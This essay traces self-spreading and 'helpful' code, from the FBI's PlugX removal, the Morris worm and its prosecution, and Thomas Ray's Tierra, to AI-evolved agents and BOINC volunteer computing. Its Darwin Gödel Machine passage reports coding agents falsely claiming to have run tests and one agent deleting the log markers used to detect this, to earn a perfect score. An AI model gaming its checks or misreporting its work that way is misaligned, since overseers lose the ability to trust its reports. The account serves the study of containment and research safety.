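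In *Return of the Anti-Zombies*, Seltzer argued that private citizens should protect their own machines and leave enforcement to people with legal authority. US authorities have since removed malware from private computers under court order. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese state used to control other people's computers, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found that they could send infected machines a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command before using it, and a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the operation.

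Unlike Welchia, the FBI's command did not copy itself. The FBI sent it only to machines that already had PlugX, after a judge with the power to refuse had reviewed the plan. The FBI had to answer for any damage, and it arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. The owners had not consented, so the court's authorisation took the place of their consent. Like the Xerox stop packet, the command relied on the target program's own code.

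An operation can be unwise even if a court has approved it. In a white paper, ESET proposed using the old objections to good viruses to check government plans to deploy malicious code. ESET was mainly concerned with code that harms its target, such as spyware, but the same check is useful for a clean-up. Deleting PlugX changed data without the owners' permission, but the FBI avoided most of the objections about control and bugs by using a command that could not spread.

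### A proposed immune system for the internet

In June 2025, Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues revived the idea of useful code that enters other people's machines. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* suggested that computers could defend their neighbours as an immune system defends a body. Each computer would scan nearby machines for malware. If it found any, it could cut the infected machine off from the network, or break in and patch it before an attacker got there. The researchers proposed this as a thought experiment and did not deploy it.

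Scanning only nearby machines should produce far less traffic than Welchia did. But the researchers acknowledged that a computer cannot easily distinguish a pacemaker from a smart light bulb, and that disconnecting or altering the wrong device could be dangerous. They suggested a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the defenders, and warned that attackers might take over the defences.

Madhavapeddy and colleagues also proposed that AI models write varied patches, so that computers would no longer all share the same weaknesses. Sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, would contain the changes while researchers measured their effects. The variety would make attacks harder, but it would also make it harder for owners to know what had changed on a particular machine. The researchers describe the defending computers as "vigilantes" that act for the local community and announce their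 intentions, though an announcement alone does not give an owner a way to refuse.

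## The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet without telling computer owners or giving them a way to refuse it. At the time, the internet linked about 60,000 computers at universities, companies and government laboratories. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

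The worm ran on two common types of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines with Berkeley versions of Unix. It could get in through sendmail, the program that handled email, because many sites had left on a testing feature that let a message run commands. It could also overwrite part of a machine's memory by sending an overlong request to finger, a service for looking up users. Its other methods were guessing passwords and using lists of machines that accepted each other's users without a password. Some sites told Spafford that the worm had quickly broken more than half their passwords.

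Morris also made the worm hard to find. It took the name of a common Unix program, deleted its own files from the disk and regularly replaced itself with a fresh process, so that none ran for long. Spafford found no instruction to damage anything and no mechanism to halt the spread. Nobody was monitoring the worm. About once in every fifteen infections, it was supposed to send one byte to a computer at Berkeley, which might have let someone count infected machines, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything.

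### How copies piled up

Morris wanted only one copy on each machine, since several would slow it down and reveal the worm. He therefore made each copy check for others. The closest an administrator could have come to refusing the worm was to run a harmless program that replied as if it were another copy. According to the appeals judges, Morris foresaw this and made the worm ignore the reply one time in seven.

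Accounts differ on how the worm checked for existing copies of itself. The judges describe a worm that checked a computer before copying itself there, and that made the copy anyway every seventh time it found one. Spafford describes a check that took place after the new copy had started running. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by members of the MIT team that took the program apart, describes the same order. If a new copy found another, one of the two, picked at random, would quit. But one new copy in seven skipped the check and kept running indefinitely.

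Spafford's chronology suggests a realistic rate of attack. Between midnight and 7.30 am, a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell, or about one every two minutes. Suppose that a similar computer already has one copy of the worm, and that 225 more get in over the same period:

- About 32 of them (225 ÷ 7) skip the check and never quit.
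- The other 193 make the check. Each time, either the new copy or the one it finds agrees to quit, so this group leaves only one permanent copy.
- A copy that has agreed to quit first goes on guessing passwords for a while. If that takes 20 minutes, about nine copies are waiting to quit at any moment.

By 7.30 the computer is running about 42 copies. More generally, if *r* copies arrive each hour and each takes *d* hours to quit, the number after *t* hours is roughly

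*N* = 1 + *rt*/7 + 6*rd*/7

The last term stays constant, but the middle one grows as long as the attacks continue. If Morris had chosen one in a hundred instead of one in seven, the computer would have had about three permanent copies by morning, and still about ten waiting to quit.

The real worm left more copies running than this. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check could time out on a busy machine, and the new copy then kept running. If this happened to half the new copies, 225 arrivals would leave more than 110 permanent ones. Every extra copy also attacked other machines, so new copies arrived faster across the network. Princeton's main computer crashed under the load.

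Morris had also counted on shutdowns to limit the worm, because shutting down a computer killed any copies on it. The judges said this usually happened every week or two. A computer that received one new copy a day would gather about two extra permanent copies in two weeks, while one that received a new copy every two minutes would gather that many in 28 minutes.

Morris could probably have discovered this beforehand by running the worm on a small test network, where a few machines attacking each other would have shown how quickly copies accumulated. The MIT team had it running on such a network, separated from the rest of the campus by a bridge, by 3.40 am on Friday, less than two days after the release. Morris had time for a trial, since Cornell's mail logs record tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October.

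Morris may also have heard about an earlier accident. McJones (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, quotes a message from Paul Winalski, who recalled accidentally taking down an internal network of about 100 machines at the computer company DEC with a worm in 1980. Winalski wrote that a project leader told the story to Morris during Morris's summer internship there. No other account confirms this.

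### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers began as a guess. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 machines had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call the percentage "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some turned the result into "at least 6,000". The GAO, Congress's auditor, used 6,000 as a maximum in *Computer Security* (1989). Spafford estimated that the worm affected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be under 3,000. Cornell's commission could not confirm any figure but thought the total was "surely in the thousands".

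Estimates of the cost vary even more. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association put it at $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". According to Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced*, most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That looks low, because the appeals judges gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per installation, and four sites at the top of that range would exceed Spafford's total. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent 500 working hours on the worm, although it attacked only one or two of the laboratory's computers.

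### Fighting the worm without a plan

Administrators had no emergency procedure, so they telephoned and emailed people they knew. Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a fix for sendmail just before 6 am on Thursday. Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read it at first because the worm had overloaded the machine that held his mail. Once he could, he forwarded the warning to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had not heard of the worm.

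The sendmail repair closed only one of the worm's ways in. That afternoon Purdue's staff found that repaired machines had been reinfected. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the repair was not enough, but had not announced it. When two of Spafford's colleagues worked out the finger attack, a mail fault stopped their explanation from leaving the university.

Many sites disconnected from the network or shut down their mail. Disconnecting kept out the worm but also the repairs. Shutting down only mail left the worm's other ways in open and delayed messages to every site further along the route. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and exchanged their analyses, but the MIT team had difficulty convincing the person who answered Bostic's telephone early on Friday that they were not the attacker.

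Morris's warning was delayed in this confusion. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message to a mailing list at 3.34 am on Thursday. It gave three steps for stopping the worm, including a fix for finger, hours before anyone else had discovered that the worm attacked that program. But a computer that relayed mail between networks was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay in reaching MIT at 26 hours, although the message's routing record shows about 50.

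The message might not have been enough even if it had arrived promptly. Sudduth didn't give his name or explain how he knew, and he ended by saying he hoped the whole thing was a hoax. Every administrator would still have had to read the message, believe it and repair their own machines. Morris had nothing like the stop packet that had halted the Xerox worm.

University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days. On 8 November more than 75 researchers and administrators met to review the incident. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) lists their eleven recommendations, including a round-the-clock coordination centre, a response team and a bank of telephone lines to distribute repairs if the network failed. The attendees also wanted legal protection for volunteers whose repairs caused damage.

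Later that month, after an intruder broke into a military computer, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Administrators could report attacks to CERT, although at first it covered only two of the internet's networks. There was still no body to which researchers could submit planned experiments for review.

### What Cornell and the Internet Activities Board concluded

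Cornell's provost appointed a six-member commission, led by the university's vice president for information technologies. *A nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989) relays the university newspaper's account of the commission's findings. On his lawyer's advice, Morris declined to be interviewed, so the commission had to infer his intentions from files, telephone records and interviews with others.

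The commission concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but probably did not mean it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted uncontrolled copying, but it found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It also found that he made only minimal efforts to stop the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. These findings fit the worm's design. Morris made it ignore its own limit one time in seven, and anyone who does that should at least work out the consequences.

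The commission rejected the defence that the worm had usefully drawn attention to poor security, comparing that defence to excusing burglary because it makes people lock their doors. According to Spafford, Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year and required the computer science faculty to approve any return.

The commission was less critical of the university. It found that nobody else at Cornell had known about the worm, and that Morris had received the department's rules against computer abuse but had apparently skipped the meetings that explained them. It criticised the wider research community for giving students no clear guidance on what to do when they discovered a security flaw, and thought it hard to blame Morris for not reporting the ones he found. It mainly proposed that a committee write a university-wide policy on computer abuse. Such a policy could prohibit harmful conduct,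 but a student with a legitimate experiment would also need someone to approve it.

The Internet Activities Board, the committee that oversaw the internet's technical development, responded in January 1989 with RFC 1087, *Ethics and the Internet*. The board condemned as unethical any activity that deliberately seeks unauthorised access, disrupts the network's intended use, wastes people's time or computer capacity through such actions, destroys the integrity of information, or compromises users' privacy.

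The board had adapted this list from a statement by an advisory panel of the National Science Foundation. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reprints both texts. The panel had condemned disruption caused "purposefully or through negligence", while the board's list covers only deliberate acts. The board separately called negligence in internet-wide experiments "irresponsible and unacceptable". That sentence matters most for research because it applies even to an experimenter who has permission for every machine but carelessly clogs the network between them. The board asked researchers for "great caution", but did not explain what precautions it expected or who should check them.

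### The conviction

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act made it an offence to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorisation if doing so damaged information or prevented authorised use, and caused a loss of at least $1,000. In May 1990 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed on two points.

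Morris argued, first, that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. He had some support in the legislative record, where a House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage". The Second Circuit judges relied instead on how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that only before the access. The judges thought this fitted Congress's stated purpose of protecting people who access someone else's files by mistake. Morris had broken into other people's computers deliberately, so he was guilty even if he never meant to disable them.

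Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which this part of the law did not punish. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and from there he could send mail to other machines and look up their users. The judges replied that he had not used sendmail or finger for anything related to their "intended function". He had used faults in them to enter computers where he had no account, and the worm had also guessed passwords. Owners who let strangers send mail to a server do not consent to everything a message can make it do. Nor did Morris's permission to use some computers on the network extend to the rest.

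### The law since then

Congress has since divided the damage offence according to the offender's state of mind. Causing damage intentionally or recklessly carries heavier penalties, but a lesser offence still covers anyone who deliberately enters a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even if they meant no harm. Congress also replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which covers practically any machine on the internet.

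The Supreme Court narrowed a different part of the Act in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. By six votes to three, the justices held that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling protects a researcher who runs a search on her own university account for a project that the university has not approved, but it would not have protected Morris on computers where he had no account.

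In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. Morris could have claimed a qualifying purpose, but his worm was not designed to avoid harm, since it hid from administrators and resisted removal. The policy doesn't prevent states from prosecuting or computer owners from suing. It also doesn't cover other kinds of research, so a biologist who released evolving programs to study evolution could not rely on it, however careful she was.

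In 2026 someone who released a worm like Morris's could still be convicted without having meant to damage anything. The law is less settled when nobody breaks in. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. Courts are also still deciding who "accesses" a website when an AI agent acts for a user, as in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

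## Tierra and the proposed internet reserve for evolving programs

In 1989, a year after the Morris worm, Thomas Ray planned to write a self-copying program in real machine code, let its copies mutate and compete for memory, and watch them evolve. Ray was a biologist at the University of Delaware who studied rain forests and had been following the news about computer viruses. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), he intended to use an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port.

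The precautions might not have contained Ray's programs. Levy points out that someone could, through negligence or sabotage, have moved a program to one of the university's shared computers, and from there it could have reached the internet. Unlike the Morris worm, Ray's programs would have kept changing, and those that were hardest to remove would have left the most descendants.

Ray took his plan to Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside a real one and breed programs in a language that only the imaginary computer could run. If somebody smuggled a program out, it would not work anywhere else.

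Ray agreed to use a virtual machine. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* later gave the danger of evolving worms as the most urgent reason for doing so. He also had a scientific reason. Real machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change stops a program from working, whereas he could design the virtual machine's language to tolerate changes. The virtual machine therefore made the experiment both safer and more likely to succeed. Cohen's experiment at USC did not have this advantage, because he needed real users to run his virus.

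### How Tierra works

Ray named the imaginary computer Tierra, Spanish for "Earth", and called the programs in it organisms. Tierra sets aside a block of the real computer's memory, usually about 60,000 bytes, and each byte can hold one instruction. The language has only 32 instructions. In January 1990 Ray put a single organism into this memory, a program of 80 instructions that he called the ancestor. It copies itself as follows:

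1. It searches for two patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its size.
2. It asks Tierra for a free block of memory of that size.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It tells Tierra to separate the two. Tierra gives the copy its own simulated processor, and both programs start copying themselves again.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each one after that. Tierra runs each organism briefly in turn. After about 400,000 instructions, roughly 375 organisms and their unfinished copies fill 80 per cent of the memory, and a routine called the reaper starts removing organisms from the top of a queue. New organisms join at the bottom, and an organism moves up whenever it makes an error, so the reaper usually removes old and faulty ones first.

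Tierra is designed to introduce mutations. It flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions the organisms execute. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy, so roughly one in 13 to one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error. Some instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

No one chooses which organisms succeed. If all organisms get equal turns, a shorter one finishes copying itself sooner and leaves more descendants before the reaper removes it.

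### The parasites

Ray expected to spend years getting anything to evolve. But Levy reports that in the first run, slightly shorter organisms soon began to displace the ancestor. Then an organism of only 45 instructions started to multiply, although Ray thought a program needed about 60 to copy itself.

He traced this kind of organism to a change in a single bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1110 marks the end of the program, and 1100 marks the start of the copying routine. If the third digit of the second pattern flips, the two become identical. The organism then treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its size as 45 and leaves the routine out of its next copy. To copy itself, the shorter program searches the memory around it for the routine and runs a neighbour's.

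Tierra's rules permitted parasitism because an organism could read and run the instructions in other organisms' memory, though it could write only in its own. The ancestor that Ray wrote only copied itself, and a reviewer who read all 80 of its instructions would have found no sign of a parasite.

In later runs, some organisms evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites then evolved a way around it. Organisms that Ray called hyper-parasites took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them. Others could reproduce only in groups, until cheats, each 27 instructions long, settled between them and exploited their cooperation. None of these organisms wrote to another's memory. Anyone who approves such an experiment therefore has to judge it by everything the simulator allows, because the original program's purpose does not limit what its descendants do.

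### A reserve on donated computers

Evolution in Tierra always stopped eventually. Ray thought that one computer was too simple an environment, because short, fast-copying programs beat anything more complicated. According to Elon University's extract from Dibbell's article, Ray found his solution in early 1994, when he realised that the global network was one enormous, loosely connected computer.

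By then Ray was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. He described his plan in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995). Thousands of people would donate spare processor time, and organisms would evolve freely across their machines. Since computers tend to be idle at night, an organism might do well by moving around the planet to stay on the night side. Ray hoped this would reward more complicated programs and set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 600 million years ago. People could then look for useful organisms and domesticate them, as farmers once domesticated wild corn, and companies could sell the results.

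According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, the reserve would run only on computers where a volunteer had downloaded and installed a Tierra server, the program that creates the imaginary computer. The server did not copy itself, mutate or move. The organisms did, but they could travel only from one server to another and had no access to a volunteer's disk or to the rest of the memory. Cohen's maintenance virus had checked for an invitation itself, whereas in Tierra the server controlled where organisms went, and the organisms could not alter the server.

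An organism could request any network address, but the server replaced it with the closest address that belonged to another Tierra server, meaning the one with the fewest differing digits. If addresses had only four binary digits and the participating machines were 0011 and 1100, an organism that requested 0111 would go to 0011, which differs in one digit, rather than 1100, which differs in three. A mutation could therefore change an organism's destination but could not send it outside the reserve.

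Ray planned to run the server at low priority, so it used only spare processor time. He also promised hard limits on how much each organism could communicate. If traffic was still too heavy, Tierra could penalize organisms for using the network, so they would evolve to use it less. Anyone would be able to observe the organisms on any participating machine.

Volunteers could shut down their servers whenever they liked, which would be "a local catastrophe" for the organisms. This is a good way to stop the organisms on a single machine, because it halts all of them however they have evolved. Ray described no way to stop the whole reserve at once, and organisms from other servers could repopulate a machine when it came back online. He also asked volunteers for a long-term commitment, and wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the internet if complexity did evolve.

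### The security review

Sun Microsystems, a computer company that supported Tierra, hired Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project's security. Shimomura had recently become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. According to Ray's list of participants, Sun also paid for Shimomura to attend a 1995 workshop on Tierra, and Eric Schmidt of Sun had agreed to provide programming help. Shimomura was independent of Ray's team but not of the project's backers. Ray does not mention Shimomura having any power to refuse permission for the project.

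In *Security* (Ray, 1995), part of the workshop's report, Shimomura distinguishes between what the builders want the system to do and not do, what they think it does, and what it really does. Finding out what it really does calls for testing, because it is sometimes very hard to prove that a system behaves as its builders believe.

Most people who worried about the project feared that organisms would escape and run wild on the internet. The participants unanimously dismissed this, since the organisms could not leave the network of virtual machines. They were more concerned about two other risks.

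One concern was that somebody might hijack the donated computers. Tierra could run any calculation, and a large reserve might become the biggest general-purpose computer in the world. Shimomura suggested that a hacker could design an organism that outcompeted the others while doing the hacker's work, such as cracking codes. Many volunteers would object to this use of their computers.

Ray replied that an organism that did extra work would copy itself more slowly, so natural selection would remove either the organism or the work. He compared it to bananas planted in a rain forest, which die. Some participants thought a talented programmer could keep such an organism alive long enough to do the work. Everyone agreed that an attacker could succeed by setting up fake servers and flooding the reserve with new organisms, though getting a useful calculation out of it might be hard. They suggested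 tools to detect such a flood.

The other risk was to privacy. Servers exchanged reports of how fast they were running so that organisms could find machines with processor time to spare. A server slowed down when somebody used the computer for other work, so a stranger who collected these reports might be able to tell when people were at their desks.

The participants wanted Tierra's documentation to explain both risks so that users could decide whether to accept them. That would have given volunteers better information than Cohen's fellow users got at USC. The *Network Tierra FAQ* omits both risks but refers readers to the workshop's report, where volunteers who followed the reference could have found them.

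Ray had gathered computers for a trial network during the workshop, partly so that Shimomura would have something to experiment with. *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) lists offers of 130 machines: 20 each from ATR, the Santa Fe Institute, Sussex University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, 23 from the University of Delaware, 16 from UCLA and 11 from the Free University of Brussels. The team did not use them all, and Shimomura decided not to run any tests during the workshop.

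There is no sign that Shimomura finished the review. The contents of Ray's *Second Tierra Workshop Report* (1996) include no item on it, and Shimomura did not attend the workshop. He had contributed useful ideas about what could go wrong, but he started with only a general understanding of Tierra, and nobody reported that he had answered his own question about what the system really did.

### An attempt to hijack the reserve

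One participant, Manor Askenazi of the Santa Fe Institute, tested the hijacking idea by trying to replace the wild organisms with programs that did useful calculations. According to *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996), he rejected fake servers as inelegant and tried to design organisms that could outcompete the wild ones. He first released organisms that copied themselves extremely fast, to crowd out everything else. They would then kill themselves, leaving the memory empty for the slower programs that did the calculations.

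Askenazi's method had not worked by June 1996, because the fast organisms evolved to stop killing themselves before he could finish. This supports Ray's view that wild organisms are hard to put to work. But Askenazi was one person trying one method, and he had left out the flooding attack that everyone expected to succeed.

His experience is also a warning about safety features inside evolving code. If every organism carries an instruction to quit when it receives a stop message, as the Xerox worms did, a mutation can break that instruction without harming the organism. When somebody sends the message, the organisms with the broken instruction survive and refill the memory. A stop mechanism for evolving code therefore must be in something that does not evolve, such as the Tierra server.

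### What happened on the network

The organisms caused trouble without leaving Tierra. In early tests on a local network in 1996, each one checked the age of its information about other machines and requested an update only if the information was old. Then mutations broke the check, and organisms began sending requests constantly, increasing the total by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ray's team made each request take ten times as much processor time and programmed Tierra to kill any organism that sent a new request before reading the last reply.

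In November 1996 Ray's team ran a larger test at several institutions. The team noticed no slowdown, but two users wrote asking the team to remove the program from their machines. The team suspected that these users had looked at a load meter and seen the processor working at full capacity.

The proposal had treated installing a server as a volunteer's agreement to take part. For the tests, Ray planned to recruit only sites that gave his developers accounts, because the developers expected to reinstall the software often. An institution could therefore agree on behalf of the people who used its workstations, much as the chairman had done at USC. Users could object afterwards, but only if they noticed that something was running.

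For the next test, in December, the team used about 140 machines at seven institutions and made the server sleep for twenty minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. (*Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) gives ten minutes for later tests.) This kept Tierra out of users' way but made the privacy problem worse, because a sleeping server reported a speed of zero, which usually meant that somebody had just used the computer.

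Over 48 hours the team collected 504,589 speed reports, of which 37 per cent were zero. It plotted some machines individually and could identify long periods of keyboard and mouse use. The researchers wanted to know how processor time varied, and nothing suggests they were interested in anyone's habits, but they had collected the information the workshop had warned about.

On 14 February 1997 someone complained that Tierra was sending storms of messages and congesting the network, and the team went back to testing inside ATR. Part of the trouble came from a routine called the apocalypse, which killed every organism on a machine from time to time. Ray had added it so that only organisms that could move between machines would survive in the long run.

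The apocalypse filled a server's memory with random instructions and left one simulated processor running. Normally organisms from other machines soon moved in. But a burst of messages could trigger a bug that stopped a server from receiving anything, so after the next apocalypse no organisms could arrive and it kept executing random instructions. About one in 64 of these instructions sent a request to another machine. The flood of requests could last for 24 hours, until the server dropped the other machines from its list because it had received nothing from them. The team removed the instruction that sent the requests, which organisms no longer needed.

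That did not solve the traffic problem. In a full-scale test in August 1997, Tierra overloaded some sites' connections and made up as much as half the traffic in and out of others. This time the team blamed the organisms' normal activity. Ray's promised limits applied to each organism, so total traffic could still grow as the organisms multiplied. The team now planned to route all traffic between sites through servers that would measure and limit the total.

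Tierra shared the network connection at participating sites with everyone else there, including people whose computers had nothing to do with the experiment. Ray's virtual machine controlled where the organisms could run, but it did not protect other people's use of the network. The Internet Activities Board had warned about negligence in internet-wide experiments eight years earlier.

### What the network version achieved

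Ray wanted organisms to develop specialised parts, as animals have blood cells and nerve cells. He counted two parts of a program as different cell types if they ran different instructions. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (1999), Ray and Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, describe a starting organism with ten cells, two that reproduced and eight that gathered information about other machines.

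For a year the organisms kept losing their information-gathering cells, because organisms that moved to machines at random did better. Then Hart found bugs that had stopped the cells from working properly. In a run that began on 3 November 1997, organisms kept both cell types through long periods of evolution for the first time. This was the project's first clear success, and it used only sixty machines, all inside ATR, although Blakeslee reported in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the organisms were roaming 150 computers worldwide.

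In some later organisms, the information-gathering cells had split into two groups with different tasks, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray called this the first indication that network Tierra could produce the kind of change behind the Cambrian explosion. He also admitted that evolution in computers had accomplished very little and that nobody knew how far it could go.

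The tests never grew much beyond 150 machines. The team had hoped to release the network version to the public in April 1997 but spent that spring looking for the causes of the traffic. *Tierra Tutorial* (Ray and Hart, 1999) still describes wildlife reserves for digital organisms as a proposal, and the organisms now need a share of people's bandwidth as well as their unused processor time.

### How far the virtual machine could be trusted

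Nobody reported an organism running outside Tierra. Ray had argued that this was impossible because an organism is only data to a real computer, and no more likely to run there than a Mac program on an IBM PC. Organisms also could not reach the real network, because the server sent and received everything for them. Charrel, who helped write the software as a student, describes it in *Tierra Network Version* (1995) as a virtual network running on a real one.

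Ray compared Tierra to email. He wrote that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data. This is a strange example, because six years earlier the Morris worm had spread partly by sending data that sendmail and finger mishandled.

The Tierra server also received data from other machines, and the storms of 1997 showed that it too had bugs. The workshop's participants had aimed to make it as secure as typical internet programs of the time. This was not a high standard, because those programs included sendmail, which had security flaws.

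Even so, an organism was very unlikely to escape by accident. It would have had to trigger a flaw in the server and contain a sequence of bytes that worked as a program on the real machine, which almost no random sequence does. Natural selection would not have helped, because an organism that was halfway to escaping would have left no more copies than its neighbours. Ray had also designed the language so that no instruction could crash the virtual machine, and an instruction that went badly wrong had no effect.

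A human attacker who found a flaw in the server could have exploited it without relying on chance, by writing real machine code and sending it to every participating computer. Fake servers would also have been easy to introduce, because a server that received a message from an unlisted machine added that machine to its list of participants.

The argument that organisms could not run on real computers was much stronger than the argument that the server was safe. Ray was prepared to give up the protection of keeping organisms off real computers when they were useful. Breeders would stop a useful organism from copying itself and mutating before companies sold it, but they might also translate it into code that ran directly on customers' machines, to make it faster.

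### Programs that AI models evolve

Some recent experiments replace Tierra's random mutations with changes written by AI models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a coding agent, a Python program that uses an AI model to fix software bugs. In each round, the system chose agents from its collection and had them rewrite their own code. It tested the new versions on programming tasks and kept those that still worked. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, up from 20 per cent.

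The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and recorded each agent's ancestry so that people could review the changes. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, and the researchers used markers in the logs to detect this. When the researchers asked the system to solve this problem, one agent, like Tierra's parasites, found an unintended way to succeed. It removed the markers and got a perfect score.

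An escaped agent of this kind would be more dangerous than an escaped Tierran organism. Python runs on almost any computer, and a coding agent is built to edit files and run commands. If the sandbox failed, the language would provide no second layer of protection.

Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept that second layer in *Digital Red Queen*, which used an AI model to write programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to compete against earlier ones. The programs are written in Redcode, a language made for the game, so they cannot run on a real computer without a simulator. This setup works well for studying how programs evolve against each other, but researchers who want to produce useful software need code that runs on real machines.

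## Volunteer computing, and computing taken without asking

Network Tierra needed volunteers who would let evolving programs move in and out of their computers. Other projects have borrowed far more computers by asking less of their volunteers. In volunteer computing, a person installs a program called a client, which does not copy itself. The client downloads a piece of a large calculation, works on it when the computer has time to spare, and sends back the result.

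Distributed.net, an early project, used volunteers' computers in code-breaking contests. SETI@home searched radio telescope recordings for signs of life in space, and Folding@home simulates how proteins fold. In 2002 the SETI@home team at the University of California, Berkeley, created BOINC, a platform on which any research group can run its own project. When Anderson, Christensen and Allen described BOINC's client software in *Designing a Runtime System for Volunteer Computing*, about 20 projects used the platform, and more than 600,000 volunteers had contributed a million computers.

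A BOINC project borrows a computer as follows:

1. A volunteer installs the client and attaches it to the project.
2. The client downloads an application, which is the project's scientific program, and the data for one task.
3. It runs the application on the data, in a separate folder for that task.
4. It uploads the results. The project's server checks them and credits the volunteer.

A SETI@home task took about two hours on a typical computer of the time, while a climate model could take several months. Both required the client to request work from the project, so the project knew which machines were taking part and could wind down the calculation by giving out no more tasks. Someone who releases a worm on the internet cannot tell which machines are running it and cannot wind it down.

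### Protecting the volunteer's computer

Climateprediction.net, a climate-modelling project developed at the University of Oxford, allows people to run its software only on machines they own or with the owner's permission. Its *Rules and Policies* add that some companies and schools forbid such projects. Folding@home's *Rules & Policies* require the owner's "explicit permission" and ban hiding the client inside another program's installer. Distributed.net removes people who run its client without authorisation and disqualifies them from winning its contests.

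These rules protect owners, but a client cannot identify the owner of the machine it runs on. In 2024, criminals installed the BOINC client on other people's computers, according to Vumetric's *SocGholish Malware Exploits BOINC Project for Covert Cyberattacks* (2024). They renamed it "SecurityHealthService.exe" to look like part of Windows and scheduled it to keep running.

Volunteers can decide how much computing power to give. BOINC lets them choose the hours when it runs, whether it waits until the computer is idle, and how many processors it uses. Folding@home runs at the lowest priority by default, and volunteers can pause it whenever they like.

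BOINC also has a good way to stop an application. The client first sends it a message to exit. If the application doesn't exit within a few seconds, the client tells the operating system to kill it. The Xerox stop packet had no second step like this. The BOINC client also sends its applications a signal every second. If the client crashes, the signal stops, and the applications should exit after 30 seconds, though this depends on the application working properly.

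Each project sets limits on how much memory, disk space and computation a task may use, and the client aborts an application that exceeds them. The client gets its usage figures from BOINC code built into the application. This is adequate for catching accidental faults, but a malicious program could presumably report almost no usage.

Digital signatures protect against a different danger, an attacker who breaks into a project's server and replaces its application with something harmful. The project signs each application with a secret key, and the client checks the signature before it runs the application. According to BOINC's list of threats, this works even if the attacker controls the server, but the key must not be stored there. Climateprediction.net signs its programs on a computer that is not connected to the internet, and so does yoyo@home, according to its *Read our rules and policies*.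 Folding@home signs its installers for Windows and macOS but not its Linux packages.

A signature identifies who approved a program, but it doesn't protect volunteers if the project itself has made a mistake or is dishonest. *A BOINC based, citizen-science project for pixel Spectral Energy Distribution fitting* (2013), which describes a project that studied galaxies, acknowledges that a BOINC application "could easily compromise" a volunteer's machine, and that volunteers trust the developers not to let this happen.

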